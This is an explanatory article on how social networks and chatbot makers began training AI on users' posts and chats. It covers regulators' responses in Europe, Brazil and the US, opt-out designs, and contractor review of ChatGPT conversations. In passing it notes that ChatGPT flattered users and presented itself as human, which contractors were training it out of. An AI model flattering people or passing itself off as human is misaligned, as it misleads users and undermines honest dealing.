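The FTC cited two of its earlier cases. In 2004 it charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with other companies, without notifying them or getting their consent. In 2023 it made a similar allegation against a genetic testing company that had expanded the range of third parties it could share existing data with. The February post applied the same principle to AI training, which neither case had tested because both were about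 sharing data.

Zoom and Adobe changed their terms quietly enough that most users noticed only months later. Both companies say they did not then train AI on customers' content, which would mean that neither case involved the more permissive practice the FTC warned about.

Figma's case is harder to judge. The company emailed its customers before the change, so it was not secret, but the new terms also covered files that customers were already storing with Figma. The FTC wrote in its post that a company that has collected data under one set of commitments cannot "unilaterally renege" on them. It did not settle whether an email and an opt-out are enough to avoid this, a question that also arises for LinkedIn and for chatbot makers that have changed their terms. The FTC's 2026 case against OkCupid did not settle it either, because the dating site had broken its privacy policy without changing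 it.

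## Social networks and data protection regulators, 2024 to 2026

Unlike Zoom, Adobe and WeTransfer, which denied training AI on customers' content, X, LinkedIn and Meta have confirmed that they train generative AI on users' posts. In 2024 each turned this on for existing accounts, or announced that it would, and left users to opt out. Regulators in Ireland, the UK and Brazil reacted within weeks, and the companies backed down there. LinkedIn and Meta later went ahead in the EU with more safeguards. No European regulator has yet decided whether a network may train on its users' posts without their consent, but a German court sided with Meta on the question in a fast-track case in May 2025.

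### Which data each company used

| Company | Posts | Private messages | Exchanges with the company's own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Public posts | Not covered by the training setting of 2024 | Users' prompts to Grok and its answers |
| LinkedIn | Public posts and profile details | None, according to LinkedIn | What users type into its AI features |
| Meta | Public posts and comments by adults on Facebook and Instagram | None, unless someone in the chat shares them with Meta AI | Questions and requests to Meta AI |

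In 2024 and 2025, regulators' work mostly concerned public posts. Strangers can read these, but few of the people who wrote them expected them to be used to train AI. Private messages became a serious issue only in 2026, when companies released AI agents that can read a user's inbox.

### X's Grok setting

X, formerly Twitter, offers a chatbot called Grok, developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late July 2024 users found a setting, on by default, that let X train Grok on their posts and their conversations with the chatbot. At first they could turn it off only in a web browser, because the phone app did not show it.

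X had already been processing the public posts of users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) for AI training since 7 May. heise online's *EU user data for AI training* reports that there was no opt-out when the collection began. X added one in mid-July, about ten weeks later. According to Brussels Signal (2024), the company argued that users could have refused all along by making their accounts private. But a private account also hides a person's posts from the public, and few people would have accepted that before they knew about the training.

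Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for X because the company's European business is in Dublin. It asked X to stop using the posts or at least to postpone the next version of Grok, and X refused. The regulator then asked the Irish High Court for an urgent injunction, the first time any lead authority in the EU had gone to court in this way. X called the case "unwarranted, overbroad" (Irish Legal News, *DPC launches High Court proceedings over X's AI tool*) and said it had been working with regulators on Grok since late 2023.

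On 8 August, about two weeks after users found the setting, X agreed to suspend the training. The agreement covered public posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). On 4 September X made the undertaking permanent and the court struck out the case, so no judge ruled on whether the training had been lawful.

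According to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024), X's undertaking concerned data from those 12 weeks. It did not clearly prevent X from training on later posts, this time with an opt-out in place. Some reports made the outcome sound broader. The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X over its Grok* reported that X had agreed to permanently stop feeding European users' data to Grok.

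In August 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained about X to the data protection authorities of nine countries. It argued that the Irish regulator's case had dealt mainly with the late opt-out and other safeguards and had not addressed the central question of whether X needed users' consent. noyb also asked how X could separate Europeans' posts from everyone else's once it had put them into a training set.

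In April 2025 the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into X. The Data Protection Commission (2025) said it would examine whether X had a lawful basis for training Grok on public posts and whether it had properly informed users. The inquiry also covers purpose limitation, the GDPR rule against using data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. At the end of 2025, after several rounds of questions to X, the regulator was still gathering information, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It had announced no decision by early December 2026. Its other inquiry into X, which opened in February 2026, concerns sexualised images that people made with Grok, not training.

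### LinkedIn: the setting before the terms

On 18 September 2024 LinkedIn members noticed a setting for improving generative AI that was on by default. LinkedIn had not yet updated its privacy policy to describe training AI on members' data. It changed the policy the same day and announced new terms of service for November. Turning the setting off did not affect training that LinkedIn had already done. In February 2024 the FTC had warned companies about changing their terms quietly and retroactively.

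LinkedIn had not trained on data from members in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, but it had included those in the UK, which has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, raised concerns, and on 20 September it announced that LinkedIn had suspended the training for UK members.

Four months later, a LinkedIn Premium subscriber filed a proposed class action in California. The complaint alleged that LinkedIn had disclosed subscribers' private messages to other companies for AI training, despite a contractual promise of confidentiality. The allegation was based largely on LinkedIn's quiet introduction of the setting, its late change to the policy, and its statement that opting out would not undo past training. LinkedIn denied the claim. The plaintiff withdrew the case nine days after filing, and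 his lawyer said LinkedIn had shown them evidence that it had not used private messages for training. The lawyer still blamed the company's late disclosure for the confusion.

This is stronger than an ordinary denial because the plaintiffs, who had the most reason to doubt LinkedIn, dropped their case after seeing the evidence. The claim about messages therefore belongs with the mistaken alarms, although the public has not seen that evidence. LinkedIn did confirm that it had trained on members' other data before updating its policy.

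In March 2025 LinkedIn told the Irish regulator that it wanted to start training on European members' data that November. Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) lists what the company changed after months of discussion:

- It wrote clearer notices about the data it would use and how to opt out.
- It reduced the amount of data and the number of years it would go back.
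- It strengthened the measures that keep the data of members under 18 out of training.
- It added filters for sensitive material on certain pages and groups, including trade union content.

In early November 2025, LinkedIn began AI training on members' data in the European Economic Area, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong. The setting was again on by default. Members could opt out with a switch in their account or through a form.

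The regulator said it "has not approved, or found compliant" LinkedIn's use of the data, but saw no need to intervene further for now. It required the company to report within five months on how well the safeguards worked.

### Meta's pause in Europe and the ban in Brazil

In May 2024 Meta began telling European users that a new privacy policy, effective from 26 June, would let it train AI on their public posts and photos. Users could object by filling in a form. On 6 June noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, pointing out that the material could go back to 2007 and that users who objected had to give reasons. The Irish regulator asked Meta to wait, and on 14 June Meta agreed to pause its plans for the EU. It called the request a step backwards for European innovation and said that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

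The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also asked for a delay. Meta resumed its plan in the UK in September 2024 with a simpler objection form. The ICO said it had not approved the plan and would monitor it.

Meta's policy had already taken effect in Brazil when the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company on 2 July 2024 to stop training on Brazilians' public content. The ANPD threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day Meta failed to comply. It said Meta was relying on legitimate interests even though the posts would include sensitive data, which Brazilian law does not allow companies to process on that basis. It also said Meta had not explained the change clearly, had made it too hard for users to object, and had not protected children's data. Meta replied that its policy complied with Brazilian law, and later in July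 it switched off some of its generative AI features in the country.

The ANPD lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta presented a plan to comply. Meta agreed to notify Brazilian users by email and in its apps, wait 30 days before training, offer a simpler opt-out form, and exclude accounts of people under 18. The authority continued to examine whether the training was lawful. Like the Irish regulator with LinkedIn, it obtained better notices and an easier opt-out, but allowed training on users' data by default.

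### The restart of May 2025 and the Cologne case

Meta returned to its European plan on 14 April 2025. From 27 May, it would train on adults' public posts and comments, and on people's questions and requests to its chatbot, Meta AI. It would not use private messages between friends and family or data from the accounts of people under 18. However, private messages could still be used if someone in the chat shared them with Meta AI.

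As with LinkedIn, the Irish regulator had negotiated changes without approving the result. Meta notified all users again, gave them more time, and made the objection form work inside its apps. It also told them how to switch all their old posts from public to private in one step. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI*, the company had to deliver a report on its safeguards, which the regulator expected in October 2025. In its annual report for 2025, the regulator said the safeguards report was still to come and was due once Meta had completed a training run with European data.

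A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, tried to stop the training before it began. It sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction on 12 May, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Hamburg's data protection commissioner meanwhile opened urgent proceedings. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that he wanted to ban the training on German users' data for at least three months. He used the GDPR emergency power that his predecessor had invoked over Google's voice recordings in 2019, which lets a national authority act even when another country's authority is the lead regulator.

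The court rejected the application on 23 May, four days before the training was to start, and the Hamburg commissioner then dropped his case. The law firm Freshfields (2025), whose briefing is favourable to Meta, calls the dismissal convincing. The judges ruled only 11 days after the application, and in such proceedings a German court examines the facts and the law only provisionally. Nobody could appeal the decision, but the organisation could still have brought a full lawsuit.

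Besides its privacy arguments, the organisation argued that Meta was breaching the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from combining a person's data from two of their main services without consent. Meta was putting posts from Facebook and Instagram into one training set. Wojtas and Mecklenburg describe this as one of the core issues in *Use of personal data for AI Training does not violate DMA*. The court held that combining means linking data about the same person across services, such as building one profile from someone's Facebook and Instagram activity. Meta was adding fragments of de-identified text from both services to a large pool, without matching them to each other. The judges acknowledged that there was no case law on the point, and the fast procedure left no time to consult the European Commission, which enforces the Act.

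### Legitimate interests against consent

The other main issue in Cologne was the legal basis, and the dispute is the same for all three networks. They all rely on legitimate interests in Europe, while noyb says they need consent. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the company's assessment covers the interest itself, the need for the data and the balance against people's rights, especially children's.

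Meta justified its interest in European posts by saying that its AI needed them to learn dialects, local knowledge and each country's humour. noyb replied that "AI" describes a technology, not a purpose, since Meta could use the resulting model for almost anything. It also cited a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's commercial interest could not justify using people's data for personalised advertising without their consent. noyb argued that if Meta needs consent to show someone a personalised advertisement, it must surely need consent to train a model on years of that person's posts.

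The comparison with personalised advertising is weaker than it looks, because advertising depends on a profile of each user, whereas a language model learns from a large mass of text and Meta has no need to know who wrote any of it. But a model can memorise some of that text, and its uses are much harder to foresee than those of an advertisement. The European Data Protection Board took a middle position in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested when the X case ended and the Board adopted in December 2024. The Board accepted that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest, and left the rest of the test to be applied case by case. Meta said the opinion confirmed that its original plan had been lawful, though the Board had not said so.

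Necessity depends on whether Meta could reach its goal with less intrusion. noyb argued that other companies had built better models without a social network's data, and that if Meta asked its European users to agree, even a small share of them would supply enough text. The Cologne judges found no alternative that would work as well and intrude less, but they had to rely largely on what Meta told them about its needs. People who agree to training may write differently from those who do not, and nobody has published a test of how much worse a model trained only on willing users' posts would be.

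The court spent most of its reasoning on the balance between the two sides. It accepted that the training would affect a very large number of people, including some who had never used Meta's services, and that the posts would contain sensitive details. Against this it set four facts:

- Meta would use only posts that were already public and that search engines could find.
- It would strip names, email addresses and postal addresses from the data.
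- It had announced its plan in 2024 and informed users through its apps and other channels.
- Users could keep their posts out by objecting or by making them private.

Sensitive data was the most difficult part. The GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing information about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation, and a legitimate interest does not lift the prohibition. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves. If Jonas writes in a public post that his friend Clara is recovering from cancer surgery, the exception does not apply to her, because she did not make the information public. The court nevertheless allowed Meta to include such posts. Drawing on rulings about search engines, which also process sensitive data in bulk, it held that the prohibition takes effect once the person concerned asks for the data to be removed.

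That solution protects Clara only if she learns about the post. It may also be a poor fit for AI, because a company cannot remove a post's influence from a finished model the way a search engine can delete a result on request. Still, Taylor Wessing (2025) expects the reasoning to matter to every company that wants to train on its customers' data.

### Whether an objection form is enough

When someone objects to a company using their data on the basis of legitimate interests, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. In 2024 Meta's objection form asked users for their reasons, which implied that Meta might reject some objections. In 2025 Meta said it would honour every objection, including those from 2024. The Board's opinion had recommended an unconditional opt-out of this kind and a reasonable interval between collecting data and training on it. Meta's revised procedure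 followed both recommendations more closely than X's had in 2024, when X trained for ten weeks before offering an opt-out switch.

noyb considers even a perfect form the wrong instrument, because it shifts the work from a company that wants data to hundreds of millions of people who did not ask for anything. The companies answer that they have told everyone. Meta notified users twice and LinkedIn sent notices as well. Notices do not prove that people read them, however, and neither company has published how many people objected.

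Even a well-designed objection form has limits. Clara can object to the use of her own posts, but Jonas's post about her stays in the data unless he objects too or she finds it and asks Meta to remove it. Her objection also affects only later training, as with opting out at Anthropic.

### Models already trained

If a regulator decides that training was unlawful, the company still has the model. The Irish regulator's settlement with X covered the posts, but the regulator announced no requirement to delete or retrain any version of Grok. xAI released Grok-2 on 13 August 2024, five days after X had agreed to suspend its use of European posts. No court established whether those posts had helped to train Grok-2.

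Under the Board's opinion, the first question in this situation is whether the model itself contains personal data. A company can call its model anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of anyone extracting people's details from it, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. The extraction experiments on GPT-2 and ChatGPT show why a company cannot assume its model meets this standard.

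If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the unlawful training does not by itself make its later use unlawful. If personal data remains in the model, the consequences depend on who uses it. When the company that trained the model uses it, an authority has to judge how far the original violation affects that use. Another company should check before using the model whether the developer obtained the data unlawfully. This matters for Meta's Llama models because many other companies have downloaded their weights.

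Authorities may fine the developer, restrict the use of the model, or order the developer to erase part of the data set. In the most serious cases they may order the deletion of the whole data set or the model. The FTC obtained such an order against Everalbum, but no EU authority has imposed one on a social network's language model. The first decision will most likely come from the Irish inquiry into Grok. X, LinkedIn and Meta all have their EU establishments in Ireland, so few other authorities can act against them under the one-stop-shop rule that decided OpenAI's Italian case.

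### Private messages reached through AI agents

In 2026 the dispute moved to data that the networks had said they would not use. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, often need access to the user's email or messages. If a woman connects an agent to her inbox to plan a family holiday, it can also read what her sister wrote about getting divorced. The sister has not agreed to this and may not know that the agent exists.

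In November 2026, X confirmed that it had suspended training on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, citing POLITICO, adds that the Irish regulator considered the practice a serious concern.

On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train on material that their agents or similar tools extracted from private message services. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) does not name the companies, but says they have committed not to do so. For more than two years the regulator has declined to say whether training on public posts is lawful, but it called training on private communications a serious intrusion on users and non-users that "is not compliant with the GDPR". It stated this as its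 position, without a decision from an inquiry, so no company has yet had to contest it in court. The regulator was still negotiating over health data and other sensitive information that agents may come across, though several companies had promised not to train on it.

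## Chatbot makers turn to training by default, 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2025 Anthropic was the only one of six large US chatbot developers that still asked consumers to opt in before it trained on their chats. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta already trained on them by default, and Amazon appeared to. Anthropic stopped requiring opt-in that autumn. Google extended its default to uploaded files in September, and in April 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code, began training on what people did with its coding assistant, Copilot. All three announced the change beforehand and left training on unless the user turned it off. The facts are therefore hardly in dispute, unlike those in many earlier cases, and the disagreement is over whether users consented.

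### Anthropic's choice screen

Until then Anthropic had promised in its privacy policy, quoted by King and colleagues, to train on conversations with Claude only if the user had "explicitly opted in". It announced the new rule on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The rule applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people used the coding tool Claude Code with those accounts. It did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

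Existing users saw a pop-up window. *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*, a briefing from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI), describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch, labelled "Help improve Claude", that was already on. Anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning off the switch agreed to both the new terms and training. Clicking "Not now" only postponed the decision. New users chose when they signed up, and the switch was also on by default there, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*.

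Anthropic first gave Claude users until 28 September to choose a setting, according to the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). It later moved the deadline to 8 October, which gave users 41 days instead of 31. After that date, they had to choose before they could go on using Claude.

For people who allowed training, Anthropic extended retention from 30 days to five years. It said the longer period would help it develop models and improve safety. Comparing the two periods is a little misleading, because the 30 days start when a user deletes a chat. A chat left in the history apparently stays there, whatever the setting.

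Anthropic exempted old conversations from training unless the user resumed them. If someone asked Claude for advice about a divorce in March 2025 and reopened the chat in November to ask one more question, the messages from March probably became available too, since Anthropic says in *Is my data used for model training?* that it may use "the entire related conversation". It also uses data from Claude for Chrome, its browser extension, but not from "incognito" chats. It excludes files that Claude reads through a connection to a service such as Google Drive, unless the user copies their contents into the chat.

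Anthropic said it made the change because users' conversations would improve its systems for detecting harmful content, so that they flagged fewer harmless chats, and would make later models better at coding, analysis and reasoning. It did not explain why data from users willing to opt in would not have been enough.

The company presented the new terms as "giving users the choice". Sydney Wheeler of Open Terms Archive, a project that records changes in companies' terms, compared the two versions in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) and described a move from opt-in to opt-out. Wheeler's description is more accurate, because users already had the choice and the new terms changed what happened if they did not make one.

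Anthropic's rules on withdrawal are now more generous than the ones ICAI described in 2025, when turning the switch off affected only future chats. Anthropic says it will also stop using earlier chats in future training runs (*How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*). The company revised its privacy policy again in July 2026 but kept the training rule (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). In November 2026 it relaxed its retention policy for its Mythos and Fable models so that enterprise customers, but not consumers, could keep prompts and responses on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

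### Google's Keep Activity setting

Google already trained on Gemini chats, so its change was narrower. It renamed the setting that controls this training from "Gemini Apps Activity" to "Keep Activity". PPC Land's *Google Gemini now learns from your chats unless you turn it off* reports that from 2 September 2025 Google would train on a sample of chats and uploads, including photos, unless the user had turned the setting off.

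The setting now covers much more than what people type. If a user shares a picture from Google Photos with Gemini, Google may use it to improve its services with the help of human reviewers. The same applies to screenshots Gemini takes while operating an Android app for a user. Google also treats chats imported from other companies' chatbots as Gemini activity, so a person who opted out of training at OpenAI and later moved their ChatGPT history to Gemini could let Google use those same conversations.

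Turning Keep Activity off stops training on future chats, which Google then stores for 72 hours. It also disables the agent Gemini Spark and the connection to Google Workspace, including Gmail and Docs. Someone who wants Gemini to search their email therefore has to leave training on or switch it back on each time. Google does offer temporary chats, which it doesn't use for training.

Even with the setting off, Google may train on any feedback a user sends, along with the previous 24 hours of chats, and may keep this material for up to three years. The settings also do not control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

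### GitHub Copilot and code "at rest"

GitHub had been stricter than either company. Before 2026 it told customers on all plans it would not train on their data, according to Classmethod's *I checked the settings* (2026), a post on a Japanese developers' blog. On 25 March 2026 it announced that from 24 April it would train on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) it promised that users who had already refused to let it collect this data for product improvement would stay opted out.

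GitHub may train on people's requests to Copilot, the suggestions they accept or edit, the code around their cursor, their comments, file names and the structure of their projects. It promised not to train on private repositories (projects that only invited people can see) "at rest". Its chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, said it chose those words deliberately because Copilot processes private code while someone is using it.

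Suppose a programmer keeps the software for a small payment business in a private repository. GitHub does not train on the stored files, but when the programmer opens one and Copilot suggests the next line, the surrounding code goes to the model, and GitHub may train on it. After a few months of such work, the company could have collected a good part of the program in pieces. Anthropic's exclusion for connected files is broader because it also covers what Claude reads through the connection.

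As evidence of the benefit, Rodriguez wrote that GitHub had trained on data from Microsoft employees over the previous year and found that programmers accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages. He did not publish figures. He also wrote, correctly by then, that the change followed "established industry practices".

GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and other companies in the group, but not with outside AI developers. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that GitHub may hire service providers to help with the training.

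Business and Enterprise customers are exempt, as are students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise online. The remaining risk for employers is that staff will work on the organisation's code with a personal account. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* barred using personal plans for its code unless the user had turned training off and obtained written approval.

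### The study of six developers' policies

King and colleagues at Stanford University published the most detailed comparison of these practices in September 2025. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. By one estimate, the six had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market.

The researchers began with each company's main privacy policy and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They then opened a new account with each service and collected whatever it showed them at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This produced the 28 documents. They marked each relevant passage by hand with a category, such as retention or human review. Most categories came from California's consumer privacy law and some from the GDPR, and the team added others to cover training. A second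 team member checked each person's work. They did not use a language model for this work because they thought it too unreliable.

The team's finding on defaults, which was tentative only for Amazon, has largely held up. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft say that they train unless the user refuses. In *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, James (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok among the tools that collect conversations to improve their answers. King and colleagues did not study Grok, but the setting that X introduced in 2024 covered conversations with it and was on by default.

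The researchers found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, and that every developer appeared to keep some data without a limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks. Meta's only commitment was to keep information "as long as we need it". They worry that such collections attract hackers, and that police or opposing parties in a lawsuit can demand them. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic now give time limits for most chats. Anthropic keeps conversations flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the scores those systems assign for up to seven years, and may keep anonymised data longer.

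The evidence on children is weaker. The team concluded that four of the six companies appear to train on minors' chats. For Google, this meant teenagers who had opted in. The team inferred it for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI because they accepted users from the age of 13 and did not mention treating minors' chats differently. Microsoft said it did not train on signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic did not accept minors but did not check ages. From July 2026, Anthropic may ask users to confirm their age or identity.

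Several companies also reserved the right to train on data from their other products. Microsoft listed its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with its ads. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but excluded private messages. The researchers found it hard to tell whether a company would use what people wrote in one product to train another, and expected this to get harder as AI agents moved between email, documents and photos. Google's current rules on connected apps support that expectation.

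### How far policies reveal practice

A privacy policy shows what a company allows itself to do. King and colleagues treat the word "may" as close to an admission, writing that a company is training on the data unless it rules the practice out. The disputes over Zoom and Adobe are a reason to be cautious about that inference, since both companies reserved broad rights and said they had never used them for training. The inference is safer for ordinary chats, because OpenAI and Anthropic say outright that they train on them. For voice recordings or data from other products, a company may have reserved the right to train without using it.

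Policies can also leave out protections. The team found that only Microsoft said it removed personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. But OpenAI had told the Italian regulator that it filtered out identifiers too, and Anthropic mentioned automated filtering when it announced its new terms. The researchers acknowledged that companies might filter data without saying so in their privacy policies, and asked where else they should tell users.

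The study's text and summary table also contradict each other in places. The text lists Amazon among the companies that accept 13-year-olds, but the table lists Amazon as refusing them. According to the text, Google and OpenAI may train on uploaded images, but the table has "No" for Google and "Not Specified" for OpenAI. The text describes Google as having no clear opt-out, while the table lists one. The table is correct on this point today, since users can opt out by turning off Keep Activity. These errors don't affect the main finding, but they make the details on minors and uploads less reliable.

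The paper lists other limits. It covers only six companies and does not draw on every document each had published. Apart from Anthropic's change, it describes the policies as of May 2025, and several changed during the study.

### The settings compared

The table shows the rules for personal accounts. The rules for Meta AI and Amazon's chatbot Nova date from May 2025, apart from Meta's European objection form. The Microsoft Copilot rules date from 2025, and the others from 2026.

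| Service | Training default | Where to refuse | How long the company keeps chats | Does refusing cover past chats? | Exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Settings, Data Controls, "Improve the model for everyone", or a request in the privacy portal | No fixed limit; 30 days after deletion, except de-identified chats | No | Business, Enterprise, Edu, API |
| Claude | Preset to on when the user chooses | Settings, Privacy, "Help Improve our AI models" | Up to 5 years for training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | Yes, for future training | Work, Government and Education plans, API |
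| Gemini | On, except for audio and Live video | Gemini Apps Activity, "Keep Activity" | 18 months unless changed; 72 hours if off; up to 3 years if reviewed | No; the user must delete them, and reviewed chats remain | Work and school accounts may have different terms |
| GitHub Copilot | On since 24 April 2026 | Settings, "Privacy" | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement | Business, Enterprise, students and teachers on free Pro |
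| Microsoft Copilot | On | An opt-out for model training | 18 months unless the user deletes them | Not stated | Signed-in users under 18 |
| Meta AI | On | No clear route; objection form in the EU | No fixed limit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Amazon Nova | Apparently on | None described | No fixed limit for some chats | Not stated | Not stated |

The differences in the fifth column matter most to people who learn late that their chats are used for training. A Claude user who allowed training in 2025 and turns the setting off today can withdraw more than a year of chats from future training runs. Turning the setting off in ChatGPT withdraws no past chats, and a Gemini user has to delete old chats separately.

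In September 2026, a developer, Edoardo Contente, argued that ChatGPT's two opt-out routes made it seem as if OpenAI might train on the chats of people who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux of OpenAI called this "flatly false", and the company's help page confirms that either route is enough, as The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) recounts.

The same article describes a more serious complaint, made on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Users reported on 9 and 10 September that they had turned training off in ChatGPT and later found it on again. One had noted the date they turned it off. Others linked the change back to an app update or a new subscription. Several people in the EU said their setting had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee replied that the company took great care over privacy, but did not explain the reports.

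These reports remain allegations, collected by an anonymous website that sets out to document AI's downsides. Nobody has shown that OpenAI deliberately switched on anyone's setting. A fault that resets preferences when an account changes would explain the reports equally well, as would a few people misremembering. If the fault is real, OpenAI may have trained on chats from users who had refused, and those users could not find out which chats were used.

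### Whether a preset switch is consent

The companies have a reasonable case, and Anthropic has the best one. It asked every existing user, described the new use in plain terms, and gave people almost six weeks to decide. After the deadline, users had to answer before they could continue, but they could refuse and keep the same product. GitHub also promised that users could refuse and keep the same product, and it respected earlier refusals. Both companies were far more open than Everalbum or Scatter Lab. Anthropic also largely avoided the retroactive change of terms that the FTC had warned about in 2024, because it did not train on old chats unless users resumed them.

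King and colleagues object that defaults largely decide the outcome, because most people leave them as they are, especially when the setting controls something they cannot see. They also criticise the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", because it suggests that people who refuse are letting others down. Interface design researchers call this technique guilt-shaming. Anthropic's "Help improve Claude" is milder but has a similar effect.

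A made-up example shows how much the default can matter. Suppose one user in ten would turn training on if it were off, one in ten would turn it off if it were on, and the other eight would click past either version without expressing a view. The company would get the chats of nine users in ten if the switch were preset to on, and one in ten if it were preset to off.

For some users, clicking "Accept" beneath a visible switch was surely a decision, as the companies can argue. But Anthropic already required everyone to answer, so it could have shown two equal buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow", with neither selected, without asking any more effort of users. A preset can save people time on a form, but this one mainly affected those who weren't paying attention.

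Chatbot makers don't train on business customers' data by default. King and colleagues call this split between consumers and businesses a two-tiered system. The AI Downside reports a similar split at Atlassian, a workplace software company that trains on customers' work by default and reserves the full opt-out for enterprise customers. The difference is partly due to contracts, since a company's lawyers would refuse such terms. That also suggests people tend to refuse the terms when they have read them.

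Under European law the switch would probably fail as consent, because the GDPR's preamble rules out pre-ticked boxes. The companies mostly rely on legitimate interests instead, as did every developer studied that mentioned the GDPR. They must then offer a workable way to object, which a preset switch can provide. In the United States the FTC has left open whether notice and an opt-out are enough.

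More accurately, these users received notice and a chance to refuse. Some did consent, and a company could estimate how many by showing a random group of new users the same screen with the switch off and counting how many turn it on.

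## Contractors reading ChatGPT conversations, and the lawsuits of 2026

ChatGPT users who leave the training setting on also let people read some of their conversations. On 14 September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported on the contractors who read them for OpenAI. OpenAI did not deny the practice, so the dispute has been over whether it had properly told users. Within a month the company faced a proposed class action over the reviewers, another over children's chats, and suits by eight states over issues including its use of children's data.

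### Project Lily

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real users' prompts. Hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT prompts, often with the whole conversation, and rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Some of the conversations contain sensitive personal information. The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less inclined to flatter people and agree with them, and to stop presenting itself as human.

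The reviewers do not see usernames. But according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, they can see a summary of the user's "memories", the notes ChatGPT builds up about a person over time, above the prompt. The summary sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for before and where they may live. A reviewer who receives a conversation about a cover letter could also learn that the user has been asking about a divorce.

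Neither report gives the number of conversations the contractors read. As a rough estimate, if 300 contractors each read 40 conversations a day, they would read three million in a year of 250 working days. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, so even if every conversation came from a different person, only about one user in 300 would have a chat read in a year. That is a small risk for any one user, but it could still affect up to three million people.

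The project's name, the instructions to reviewers and the memory summaries come from 404 Media's reporting. OpenAI has admitted the human review, and acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can get past its attempts to remove them. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review too. Constantin says this applies to users who switch the setting on, but Anthropic turns it on by default.

### How a rating changes the model

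Developers usually turn such ratings into training by first building a separate reward model, which predicts which of two replies a reviewer would prefer. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between the scores determines the prediction:

P(reviewer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he is leaving his job to sell candles and asks what it thinks. In reply A, ChatGPT asks how many months of rent he has saved, and in reply B, it calls the plan brilliant. At first the reward model scores A at 0.2 and B at 1.0, so it predicts a 31% chance that the reviewer prefers A. The reviewer, told to mark down flattery, chooses A. The training program then adjusts the reward model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. After many such judgments, A might score 1.3 and B 0.1, which would raise the predicted chance to 77%.

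Next, the chatbot writes replies to many other prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes the high-scoring replies more likely. In this way, a few hundred reviewers can affect the answers that hundreds of millions of people get.

Training a model on which replies people prefer probably carries less risk of memorisation than the fine-tuning in the extraction experiments, which taught the model to reproduce answers containing users' names and addresses. The risk returns if a contractor writes a better answer that repeats the user's details and OpenAI fine-tunes on it. Otherwise, the main loss of privacy in Project Lily is that a stranger reads the conversation.

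### How the Privacy Filter works

OpenAI says it runs conversations through its Privacy Filter before reviewers see them. Older filters mostly search for fixed formats, such as phone numbers. Privacy Filter is a small language model that OpenAI converted from writing text to labelling it, so it can also use the surrounding words to identify private information.

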